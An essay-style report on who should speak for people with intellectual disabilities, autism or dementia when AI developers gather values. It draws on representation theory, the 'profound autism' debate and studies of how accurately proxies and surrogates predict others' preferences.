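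In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. A representative may have formal authority, as a court-appointed guardian does. She may resemble the people she represents, which is descriptive representation, or stand for them as a symbol, as a famous Paralympian might. She may also act in their interests and respond to their wishes, which is substantive representation. A guardian can have full authority over Derek's money without knowing what he enjoys, and another man with an intellectual disability can resemble him closely but hate the drums that Derek likes.

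The evidence is mixed on whether representatives who resemble a group act on its behalf. Mansbridge describes Irene Diamond's research on New Hampshire, which had the highest proportion of women legislators of any American state. Most of these women didn't see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year in 1972 and attracted many older homemakers with little interest in a political career. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress, concluded that electing more of them wouldn't necessarily advance Black people's tangible interests.

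However, women legislators have usually been the ones to raise sexual harassment and violence against women. In Illinois, a commission on the status of women, made up mostly of legislators, proposed the bill that made rape in marriage a crime. Shared experience seems to help most in getting a neglected subject discussed at all, which is what the AI consultations did worst.

Shared experience matters less when people can hold their representatives accountable. Mansbridge observes that a right-handed politician will vote for left-handers' interests if enough left-handers would otherwise vote her out. Derek can't vote out a chatbot's product team. If he were paying for the product, he could stop, but that wouldn't prevent the housing officer from using it to write about him.

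### The perfect questionnaire

If Derek's sister filled in a questionnaire for him and got every answer right, he could still object that it was his to fill in. The Committee bases the duty to consult on personal autonomy and on everyone's legal capacity to take part in decisions, which Article 12 of the convention also protects.

Mansbridge describes another harm, this one to the whole group. If people of a certain kind are never among those who decide, everybody else comes to believe they aren't fit to decide. She cares more about how this affects the advantaged than about giving the disadvantaged role models, because the advantaged have more power. An engineer who has argued with Derek about a chatbot's manners will probably write different rules from one who has only seen his data in a spreadsheet.

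Taken literally, though, the complaint about being spoken for would apply to every consultation. The 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI spoke for more than 250 million American adults, and presumably few of those adults felt wronged. Most people who follow AI news missed out by chance, whereas the organizers' design would have excluded someone like Derek. He also is not wronged if he picks a friend to speak for him. The argument therefore supports a fair chance of being asked and a say in who speaks for him, but it doesn't require that Derek take part in every consultation himself.

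### Mansbridge's "contingent yes"

Mansbridge gives a "contingent 'Yes'" to the question of whether representatives should share the experience of the people they represent. Choosing them on that basis has disadvantages, which she thinks are most worth accepting in four situations: when distrust makes communication difficult; when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning nobody has yet worked out positions on them; when others have long treated the group as unfit to rule; and when its members don't see the institution as legitimate.

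Mansbridge's example of distrust comes from the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written sex equality into the US Constitution. Senator Birch Bayh, who was sympathetic to the campaign, suggested wording based on an existing amendment. The campaigners, who already distrusted him, rejected it as too weak. One of his young staffers reportedly called them "hysterical", which probably added to the distrust. Mansbridge thinks a trusted woman senator might have persuaded them to accept similar wording, and that the amendment would then very probably have passed, though this can't be tested. She also reports more systematic evidence that the value of having a representative from one's own group varies. Black constituents were more likely to contact a Black representative than a white one, while women were no more likely to contact a woman than a man.

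Conversations with chatbots are a good example of uncrystallized interests. Political parties don't campaign on how readily a model should refer a disabled man to his carer, and few disability organizations have had long to think about it. In Mansbridge's summary, Anne Phillips's *The Politics of Presence* (1995) argues that parties offer voters ideas in packages, and that excluded groups need to be present partly because their concerns may not be in any of the packages. Similarly, people choosing among four ready-made replies on a screen may find that none reflects their concerns.

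Others have also long judged people with intellectual disabilities unfit to decide. According to the Committee, many countries refuse legal status to self-advocacy organizations because the law denies their members legal capacity. There is less evidence on legitimacy, because Anthropic didn't publish a separate figure for disabled people when it surveyed Americans' trust in AI companies.

So Derek's case meets at least three of the four conditions, but Mansbridge's argument nearly excludes him. She quotes the political theorist Pennock's jibe that "no one would argue that morons should be represented by morons." She replies that choosing more representatives from an underrepresented group needn't lower the standard, provided the group's absence has nothing to do with its members' ability to do the job. She concedes that ability could explain the absence in Pennock's example.

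Whether people can speak for themselves depends on the job. Derek couldn't draft a statute or a model specification, but AI developers already employ plenty of people who can. He can watch a supporter act out two replies, choose one and be visibly annoyed by the other.

How many people a developer needs from each group also depends on whether the project counts votes or holds a discussion. When it counts votes, Mansbridge's argument implies that each group should carry weight in proportion to its numbers. In a discussion, one person can in theory supply a missing fact or perspective, but she thinks that in practice disadvantaged groups usually need more than one, because people develop ideas together and may not voice an unpopular view alone.

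Members of the same group also disagree with one another. Mansbridge contrasts two Black congressmen. William Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee, didn't support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. A Congress with only one of them would have represented Black Americans less well. She considers the greatest drawback of choosing representatives from the group they represent to be essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential nature, so that any woman can represent all women. She therefore prefers flexible arrangements to permanent quotas. Constituents may also stop checking on a representative who seems to be one of them. A company with a single autistic adviser runs both risks, and could reduce them by appointing several autistic advisers who disagree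 and replacing them regularly.

### Who gets invited

Táíwò begins with a phone call in which Helen, a freelance journalist, offered to hand him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a philosophy professor on the tenure track and had never lived in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had grown up in one, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

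Táíwò calls the wider problem elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. Schools, immigration rules and prisons filter people long before anyone decides whom to invite, so someone who says "listen to the most affected" usually ends up listening to the member of the group who is already in the room. He also thinks that deferring to that person excuses everybody else from judging for themselves and answering for the result.

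An AI company looking for a disabled adviser might choose someone who can read a long specification, travel to San Francisco and take part in a panel discussion. She might be excellent, and she could speak from experience about airlines and job interviews, but that experience wouldn't tell the company much about living in a group home.

None of this is a reason to go back to advisers who aren't disabled, since they have usually come through the same filters and also lack the disabled adviser's experience. Táíwò himself says that deference is often better than what came before, but he wants people with influence to build new rooms, as the residents and scientists did in Flint. He answered Helen by suggesting that they write something together. For an AI developer, this could mean taking the drum-kit exercise to a day centre and paying a self-advocacy group to run it.

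### Could good principles do the job?

Another objection is that asking people, however fairly, is the wrong way to find values for AI. A majority can be prejudiced, and some of the people a system affects will never be among those who answer. A sound principle would protect those affected regardless of who took part.

*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) takes this approach. It derives five values from what human existence requires: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. Few people would reject these values, but they don't settle whether a chatbot should send Derek to his carer, because both replies about the drum kit are compatible with all five.

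Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for fair principles that people with widely different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral principles. One way to look for them is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. A person who might turn out to be Derek has a selfish reason to care how the rules treat him.

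In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. Those who didn't know whether they would be well or badly placed in the group were more likely than those who did to choose the principle of putting the worst-off first. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stick to it after learning their position.

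These results are encouraging because they suggest that people will accept rules that favour a disadvantaged minority if they choose before they know which side they are on. However, the experimenters had already defined what it meant to be badly off, and people disagree about that in Derek's case. The veil removes a kind stranger's self-interest, but she still knows no more about Derek's life than she did before. When she imagines having an intellectual disability, she may mostly imagine being cheated, and so choose a chatbot that keeps checking with the carer.

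*Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and theories of justice, warns that alignment can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities. It also discusses another of Rawls's methods, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. The method has to start from somebody's judgments about cases, and most moral philosophers would be unlikely to come up with Derek's judgment of Reply A. Gabriel's standard also depends on endorsement, so somebody has to find out whether people endorse the principles.

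Principles are still useful for limiting what participants can do to one another. A developer could adopt a rule against demeaning disabled people before consulting anyone, and refuse to let a vote overturn it. People like Derek could then help work out which replies are demeaning.

### People who cannot take part without others

The motto of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organization led entirely by autistic people, is "nothing about us without us," according to The Day's *Rift over 'profound autism' reveals a community's deeper divide*. The network is in a long dispute with some parents of autistic people who speak little or not at all and need constant care. The two sides disagree about whether the motto can work for these parents' children.

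In 2021 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for autistic people who need access to an adult around the clock. *Developing a consensus research definition for profound autism* (Siegel, Lord and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition, which covers people aged eight or over who need supervision to stay safe and can't do most daily tasks alone. They must also have an IQ below 50, speech limited to single words or fixed phrases, or both. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now estimates that nearly 17% of autistic eight-year-olds have profound autism, down from 27% in 2023, partly because of a more precise definition (The Transmitter, *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition*, 2026).

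Gaudio (2025), who writes for the National Council on Severe Autism and has an autistic sibling, makes the parents' case against the slogan in *10 Disability Slogans and Legal Terms*. She argues that it can only include people "able enough to sit at the table," and that people with severe autism end up with no representation if they must represent themselves. Their inclusion has to come through parents, caregivers and guardians, she says, and the movement is mistaken to call this silencing. The American Academy of Pediatrics makes the related point in *A Primer on the Words We use to Describe Autism* that autistic self-advocates by definition have more advanced communication skills, so their experiences don't reflect those of autistic people with significant communication impairments.

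Alicia Mesa's son Pablo, who is 24, wears a football helmet because he hits his head hard when something is wrong and he can't say what. In *Push to split autism spectrum by severity sparks controversy*, an April 2026 PBS report by Woodruff, Fecteau and Quran, Mesa said she had lost count after 15 agencies turned his case down. She wants a separate diagnosis for people like him. She fears that if exhausted parents can't speak up, he could "disappear completely from the conversation."

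Self-advocates reply that the label combines traits that often occur separately. In comments to a federal committee, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2022) pointed out that some autistic people who speak fluently need constant support, while some who don't speak need much less. Many nonspeaking people have never had proper access to communication aids, so what they can do today is poor evidence of what they could do. The network fears that the label will lower expectations and push people into restrictive services. *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"* (Kapp, 2023) reviewed the research and found that minimally speaking autistic people can communicate, especially with responsive partners, and can advocate for themselves. The people around them may help or hinder this.

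Jordyn Zimmerman, who also spoke to Woodruff and colleagues, is a 31-year-old nonspeaking autistic woman. At school she hit other people and banged her head on walls, and the adults in charge thought her autism was too severe for her to learn alongside her peers. At 18 she started using a communication app on an iPad. She now has a master's degree and works on inclusive teaching. She thinks the proposed label "profound autism" would probably apply to her.

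Zimmerman's story is good evidence that confident adults can misjudge a person for years, but not that everyone in the same category would do as well with an iPad, and parents have reason to resent that suggestion. Still, nobody could have identified her in advance, so a developer who went straight to the parents would miss others like her. Accepting only self-advocates would also leave out accounts like the one about Pablo's helmet.

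Pablo does express some preferences himself. At the start of the PBS report, a computer voice says "Pizza. Car," and his mother works out that he wants to go out for pizza. With some interpretation, he can speak for himself about lunch, but she speaks for him about state services. This is consistent with Gaudio's claim that people with severe autism cannot participate *independently* in public life. It is harder to reconcile with the UN committee's claim that everyone can participate fully, unless full participation can include another person doing most of the interpreting.

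Parents may also have interests of their own. A mother who hasn't slept properly in twenty years may want a residential place for her son more than he does. The parents whom officials hear from are also a selected group, since parents like Mesa can't easily travel to Washington. The National Council on Severe Autism does limit whom it claims to speak for. Its secretary, Amy Lutz, told The Transmitter that it doesn't represent people who can advocate for themselves. But somebody still has to decide who can, and would probably have judged Zimmerman wrongly at 17.

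There is a practical argument for having a separate category for severely affected autistic people. Siegel and colleagues report that the share of autism treatment studies that include them has fallen steeply over two decades. A developer could make the same mistake by recruiting fifty autistic people, none of whom needs round-the-clock care, and reporting that it had covered autism.

The researchers' own procedure, however, would not satisfy many self-advocates or parents. The steering committee chose 137 people to invite. Of the 70 who answered the first survey, 59 were clinicians or researchers, seven were family members and two were autistic. In the second survey, 59 of 78 respondents (76%) accepted the proposed definition, which needed 75% to pass. With one fewer acceptance, the definition would have failed. An AI developer could avoid relying on the disputed label by recording how each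 participant communicated, how much help they had and who gave it.

The two sides agree on some things. The network joined Autism Speaks and other organizations in calling for more investment in research and services, in the Autism Society's *Leading autism organizations release joint statement on upholding scientific integrity* (2025). Mesa and Zimmerman also explain head-banging in much the same way, as something a person may do when they can't get a message across. If a support worker asks a chatbot why a man has started hitting himself, both women would presumably want it to suggest that he may be trying to communicate. They might well disagree about whether it should also recommend a specialized residence. A developer could get well-argued answers to that question from the network and the parents' council, but neither answer would come from Pablo.

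## How accurately does one person report what another values?

Derek's sister has known him for decades, so if a developer sent her the questionnaire about the drum kit, most people would trust her to answer roughly as he would. Researchers have often tested how closely a proxy's answers match the person's own by asking each of them the same questions separately. The questions have nearly always been about health.

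### Right order, wrong numbers

Suppose five people rate their own lives out of ten, and each person's sister and brother then rate that life too.

| Person | Own rating | Sister's rating | Brother's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The sisters' ratings have a correlation of exactly 1 with the five people's own, because every rating is three points too low, which leaves the order and the gaps between people unchanged. A researcher who reported only the correlation would call the sisters perfect proxies, but a council that read their answers would conclude that these fairly contented people were struggling.

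Agreement is a stricter test because the numbers themselves have to match. One common measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, lowers the proxies' score for any gap between the two averages. It is twice the covariance, divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared gap. For the sisters, it is (2 × 1.04) / (1.04 + 1.04 + 3²), or about 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The brothers make the opposite mistake. Their average is 7.6, the same as the average of the people's own ratings, but their correlation is −0.54, and they give the highest score to the least happy person. Comparing only the group averages would not reveal this error. A developer who had asked enough of the people themselves to discover the gap in the sisters' answers could correct it by adding three, but adding a constant would not fix the brothers' answers.

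A proxy's ratings often correlate with the person's own but are consistently higher or lower. *HRQoL in Barth Syndrome* compared how children with Barth syndrome, a rare genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles, and their parents rated the children's quality of life. The parents' ratings correlated with the children's on every scale, but were also lower on every scale.

Percentages can also mislead when nearly everyone wants the same treatment. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said which treatments they would want after a stroke, and their proxies predicted the answers. The proxies were right 76.5% of the time overall, and 96% of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients said yes to the drug and 97.5% of the proxies predicted yes, so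 pairing them at random would have produced about 95% agreement. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.18 for the drug and no higher for any of the other choices.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost everyone gives the same answer, but the raw counts are just as discouraging. Five patients would have refused the drug, and their proxies predicted one of those refusals. Nineteen would have chosen a procedure to remove the clot over the drug, and their proxies identified two of them. The proxies knew what people generally want but rarely recognized when a patient wanted something else. If most people would prefer a chatbot that sounds responsible, Derek, like those nineteen patients, has a minority preference that a proxy may well miss.

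### Carers and the people they know

Much of this research concerns dementia. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies, mostly relatives, completed the same quality-of-life questionnaire. The proxies usually gave lower ratings. Proxies who gave their own view of the person's life rated it 0.53 standard deviations lower than the person did, and those who tried to answer as the person would rated it 0.25 lower. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the first gap would move a typical person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 30th from the bottom, and the second to about 40th.

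Better instructions thus seem to halve the gap in level, but they do less to improve accuracy about individuals. Six of the studies measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, for which researchers usually consider anything under 0.5 poor. The correlation averaged 0.26 for proxies who gave their own view and 0.36 for those who tried to answer as the person would, and the margins of error overlap.

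Four-fifths of the comparisons that Engel and colleagues collected came from proxies who gave their own view, so many of the apparent failures of prediction in this literature come from people who weren't asked to predict. But asking proxies to answer as the other person would doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, relatives of 63 residents of aged-care homes answered both ways, and the residents' average rating of their own lives was higher than the relatives' average under either approach.

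Studies of people with intellectual disabilities also tend to find that they rate their own lives more highly than others rate them. *Walk well*, the protocol for a trial of a walking programme, summarizes earlier work as showing that proxies and disabled people agree adequately on objective matters but poorly on subjective ones. In Ireland, observers' scores correlated at 0.91 with disabled adults' own scores for independence but only at 0.69 for wellbeing, according to *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults*. Because these are correlations, the observers could still have consistently scored lower or higher than the adults did.

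Dementia shows a similar pattern. In *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers*, patients rated their psychological lives at 69.9 and their social lives at 74.7, while their carers rated them at 59.2 and 59.4. The gap in physical health was smaller (73.4 against 67.4) and could have been chance in so small a study. But proxies aren't always reliable about physical health. In *Quality of Life in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*, third parties rated both physical and emotional well-being significantly lower than the people themselves did.

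*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a 2023 systematic review, comes closest to Derek's disagreement with Reply A. Adults with Down syndrome and their proxies agreed that many of these adults were poorly integrated into their communities. They disagreed most about independence, which younger adults often felt their caregivers were restricting. A carer is badly placed to judge whether she is the reason someone doesn't go out more, even though she can easily count how often he goes out.

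The sources contradict each other on autism. *Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life* describes correlations between autistic adults' answers and their informants' as typically low, while *Associations between Social Experiences and Psychological Health for Autistic Youth* cites three studies as showing good correspondence for adults with autism or intellectual disability. Parents in the youth study were given the right instruction, which was to answer as their son or daughter would, "NOT how you would respond".

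There is also no reliable ranking of proxies. The youth study cites evidence that, across developmental conditions, relatives agree with the person more closely than staff do. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, found the reverse in Japan, where homecare nurses' ratings matched the answers of people with dementia more closely than family members' ratings did. These results would not help a developer choose between Derek's sister and his support worker.

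### What would he have wanted?

Ratings of someone's life are only indirect evidence of what that person values. Research on medical decisions provides more direct evidence because it concerns choices. When a patient can't decide, American doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, and ask what the patient would have chosen, not what the surrogate would prefer. Medical ethicists call this the "substituted judgment" standard.

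*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict which treatments patients would want. Patients imagined, for instance, that a stroke had left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and said whether they would want doctors to restart their hearts. Their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

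Surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences better than chance, and several studies found that physicians did worse than surrogates. But Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, found that a crude rule based on what most Americans want was as accurate as surrogates in the scenarios where they could compare the two.

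The 2006 review also found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. The first finding matters for direct representation. Derek may have good reasons to let his friend from the drumming group speak for him instead of his sister, but he shouldn't assume that the friend will guess better.

It is less clear whether discussion makes surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that included scenarios of dementia or cognitive impairment and found a median accuracy of 71%. In five of the articles, surrogates who had taken part in some form of planning or discussion were more accurate. One of these, a 1998 study of 300 pairs, found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the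 patient had talked about end-of-life care in detail. But a study of 2,750 couples found no improvement from informal conversations or from formally appointing a decision-maker. Couples who talk may already know each other better, so a positive association doesn't show that talking helped.

Talking does seem to make surrogates more confident, but confident surrogates can still be wrong. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. Yet 41.8% were wrong about whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner, even when "important" and "very important" were counted as the same answer. The error rate was 42% among those who thought they knew their partner's wishes. People who claimed to know "very well" were slightly more accurate, getting about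 two-thirds of an item more exactly right out of 11.

The couples did much better on pain, where only 7.5% were wrong. But nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, so a correct answer is poor evidence of knowing one's partner. This is even clearer for life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery, where the couples predicted each other's exact answer 81.3% of the time, more often than on any other item. Since 94.6% of respondents would refuse such treatment, someone who always guessed "refuse" would have been right more often.

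Most of these subjects could speak for themselves, and accuracy may be lower for people who need a proxy. Clayton and colleagues cite a Hong Kong study in which carers predicted whether older people would want to live in residential care. The carers were right 79.5% of the time about people without cognitive impairment and 62.5% of the time about people with it.

### The disability paradox

Outsiders may be further off than relatives. Many people with serious disabilities say they live well when others expect the opposite, a finding that Albrecht and Devlieger named the "disability paradox" in 1999. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, they interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported an excellent or good quality of life.

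Locked-in syndrome, the extreme case, leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. They may communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with the condition, asking them to rate their present life from −5 (the worst period they had ever been through) to +5 (the best period before they became locked in). Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 (72%) rated their lives at zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

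The 72% figure counts a rating of zero as happy, which is generous. It also leaves out 77 people who never replied and 26 whose questionnaires were incomplete. Those 26 had more pain and less education than the people who were included. If everyone missing was unhappy, only 47 of 168 people, or 28%, were happy. That is probably far too pessimistic, but nobody knows where between 28% and 72% the true figure is. Everyone also answered through a helper. Bruno and colleagues asked the helpers in writing not to influence the answers, but a man whose wife is holding the form may not want to tell her that this is the worst time of his life.

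Even so, a substantial number of people in a condition that many outsiders think worse than death said their lives were good. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a smaller follow-up that surveyed 39 locked-in people in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life, and the severity of their physical disability in 2007 didn't predict how they felt in 2013.

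Disability may still affect happiness. *Quality of life and subjective well-being comparison* shows that people with spinal cord injuries in China reported lower life satisfaction than healthy people, and that their most common result was slight dissatisfaction. Training a chatbot to assume that disabled people are content would be the same kind of mistake as training it to assume that they are miserable.

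Bruno and colleagues also report that only about half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. This finding matters more for eliciting values, because a proxy who knew exactly how happy these people were could still have been wrong about whether they wanted to be resuscitated.

### Where the errors come from

One cause is projection, in which the proxy fills gaps in their knowledge with their own preferences. Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, measured this in 22 couples who had been together for almost 32 years on average. Each partner stated the lowest price they would accept for various lifestyle items, and how many extra years of life they would want in exchange for giving up various health benefits. Each also predicted the other's answers.

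For the lifestyle items, people's predictions correlated at 0.45 with their own answers and at 0.33 with their partner's actual answers. For the health items, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.39. When Tunney and Ziegler controlled for people's own preferences, predictions still correlated with partners' answers at about 0.25 for both kinds of item, so partners did know something about each other, but not a great deal. For the lifestyle items, the longer a couple had been together, the more their predictions depended on their own tastes.

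Projection, or assuming that another person shares your values, is a sensible shortcut when two people are alike. Someone who hates hospitals will often be right about a spouse who also hates them, even without knowing the spouse's view. Projection works less well when a woman who manages her own money reports the values of a sibling who needs permission to buy a drum kit.

Proxies may also dwell on what the person has lost. Engel and colleagues describe interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers, while carers compared them with how they used to be. A daughter may see a retired teacher who can't follow a novel, while her father sees that he is doing better than the man across the corridor. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* notes that surrogates sometimes remember patients as having been more independent before their illness than they were, which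 can make the loss seem greater. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* warns that the values someone expressed before an injury may no longer be the ones by which they judge their life. Even a proxy who remembers those values perfectly could therefore report wishes that the person has given up.

Some information never reaches the proxy. Derek's sister knows that he goes drumming on Thursdays, but she may not know what he enjoys about it, or that he dreads having to ask her for money. People hide some things from relatives in particular. Several studies suggest that people hide how much they worry about being a burden, or that their relatives fail to notice it. Clayton and colleagues cite a study of 228 pairs in which carers underestimated how important it was to people with dementia not to be a burden.

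Butt, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Patient and Care Partner Values when Considering Dementia Treatment Outcomes*, asked 47 people with dementia and 154 care partners to divide 100 points among six possible benefits of treatment. The typical person with dementia gave 16 points to reducing their family's stress, while the typical care partner gave it 10. Care partners gave more to reducing agitation and combativeness, 15.5 points compared with 10. Care partners were stating their own priorities, so these differences don't measure how accurately they would predict the other person's. But if a care partner filled in a questionnaire on behalf of someone with dementia and answered from her own point of view, her answers would reflect her own priorities.

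The care partners don't seem to have wanted less agitation for selfish reasons, since they gave fewer points to relief for care partners than the patients did. Conflicts of interest in families often take this form, where a carer wants something that would make her own day easier and sincerely believes it would also be good for the person she cares for. She may be right, but neither she nor anyone who reads her answers can easily separate the two motives.

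Some proxies don't try to predict what the other person would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Five said they would not use a tool that predicted the patient's wishes, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some of them may well have chosen wisely, but their decisions would be misleading evidence of what the patients wanted.

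### Whose mistake is it?

This section has so far treated the person's own answer as correct, which is sometimes unfair to the proxy, because people forget, misread questions and play down their difficulties. Some tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. *Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life* points out that even autistic people who answer fluently may understand a standard question differently from the people it was designed for. Bruno and colleagues note that people with paraplegia may remember their past as happier than it was, which would distort any scale that uses the past as a benchmark.

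In dementia research, a gap between a person's own answers and someone else's answers about them can be treated as either one's error. Engel and colleagues treat it as a disagreement between raters and take the person's own report as the "gold standard". Researchers who study awareness use a similar gap to measure how poorly the person understands their condition. *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia* compared reports from 916 people with mild to moderate dementia with those of the spouses or partners they lived with, and most of the partners reported more difficulties. Some of the people with dementia had surely stopped noticing their own mistakes. But carers' ratings were more closely related to the person's mood and behaviour problems than to their cognition, so they aren't a neutral measure of the person's difficulties either.

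Whether to believe a person or someone close to them depends on the question. If a man with dementia says he still cooks for himself and his wife says he hasn't used the stove since March, she is probably right. If he says he would rather make his own toast, even if he burns it, than have her make it, she may think that foolish, but she can't correct him about what he prefers. He might prefer something else if he understood the risk of fire, so a developer that wants informed values will sometimes need facts from his wife and preferences from him.

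For some people, no self-report is available to compare with a proxy's. *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor* (2026), a review of research on people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities, found wide agreement that proxies are necessary and should know the person well. The review concludes that no group of proxies can be called more accurate than another, because the people they speak for can't confirm or challenge their reports. It also found that proxies tended to report what they could observe or felt comfortable discussing, which wasn't necessarily what mattered most to the person.

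Researchers can measure a proxy's accuracy only when the person can answer, which is when a proxy is least necessary. Applying the results to people who can't answer is a guess. Engel and colleagues found that when proxies gave their own view, the gap between their answers and the person's own grew from 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia to 1.28 in severe dementia, although the severe figure rests on only four comparisons. Proxies may get worse as they lose the ability to ask the person, the person's own answers may become less dependable, or both.

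Discarding proxies would still be wrong where nothing else exists. Alicia Mesa knows why her son Pablo wears a helmet, and a developer that refused to hear it from her would learn nothing about people like him. But whether someone needs a proxy can change. In *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life*, researchers adapted a questionnaire into simple sign language for deaf adults with intellectual disabilities. The adults' answers correlated with their scores on a second measure of quality of life, while ratings from three kinds of proxy did not. Anyone who had started with the proxies would have had no reason to suspect that the adults' own answers would correlate with the second measure.

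### From feeding tubes to drum kits

None of these studies asked a proxy to predict which of two chatbot replies someone would prefer, and most of the scenarios behind the 68% and 71% figures concerned life-saving treatment, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to AI. The usual direction of error is also little help in predicting how proxies would misjudge preferences about chatbots. A sister who thinks Derek's life is worse than he thinks it is might want a chatbot to be more protective of him or to let him have some fun.

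The most relevant evidence is about everyday values, and it is not much more encouraging. Tunney and Ziegler's couples were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting each other's answers on lifestyle items than on health items. Clayton and colleagues cite a study of 267 pairs, each made up of a person with cognitive impairment and their carer. The carers generally knew which values mattered to the other person but underestimated how much most of those values mattered. On the −10 to 10 scale that Hitzig and colleagues used for CoVal, those carers would tend to get the sign right but the number too low.

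Surveying more proxies wouldn't correct errors like these, and it could make the developer more confident in a wrong result. Suppose 80 out of 100 people like Derek prefer Reply B, and each of their proxies has a 68% chance of reporting the preference correctly. On average, the developer would record about 61 votes for B, which would still win, but by about 22 votes instead of 60. If the proxies err only on the side of caution, reporting A for 40% of the people who want B and never making the opposite mistake, B gets 48 votes and loses.

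People can judge a chatbot's reply more directly than they can judge being in a coma. A healthy person who imagines being unconscious is guessing about their own future wishes, and the surrogate has to predict that guess. Derek can read a reply today and react to it. His sister can read it too, which may help her if she has to answer for him. Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment with only 14 pairs, in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others heard a verbal description. All of those who watched the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard the description. The two people in a pair may often have been picturing different things.

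A developer that uses proxies can at least tell them whether it wants their own opinion or their best guess at the person's, and record the two separately. It can ask Derek's sister about things she has seen, such as how long he concentrates or what he does when a voice on the tablet annoys him, and ask Derek himself what he thinks of Reply A. With Pablo, it may have to ask his mother both what she has seen and what he thinks of the reply. It could also ask a support worker who knows him well. If their answers differed, the developer would know that at least one of them was wrong about Pablo, but not which.

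## Can a language model stand in for people who were not asked?

Interviewing both Derek's sister and his support worker would take a developer at least an afternoon. A language model could answer for Derek within seconds, and for ten thousand other people by the evening. It would also save a lot of money. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one company charges tens of thousands of dollars to put a ten-minute survey to 1,000 people, and costs have risen because fewer people respond. Surveying people who need picture symbols and a supporter presumably costs more per answer, so developers would save the most by simulating the people whom ordinary surveys already miss.

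### Descriptions, twins and survey data

The quickest way to simulate a participant is with a demographic prompt, which describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person would. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (2024) used descriptions of real respondents to an American election survey. It had ChatGPT answer as each respondent when asked about their feelings toward various social and political groups.

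A digital twin simulates one person. The developer gives the model that person's words, such as an interview transcript or a completed questionnaire, and asks it new questions. A developer can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on past survey results so that it learns what share of each group gave each answer.

Building a twin of Derek would require interviewing him, and fine-tuning a model would require survey answers from people like him. Only a demographic prompt can produce answers for someone no researcher has met, and it relies on whatever the model learned about such people in training.

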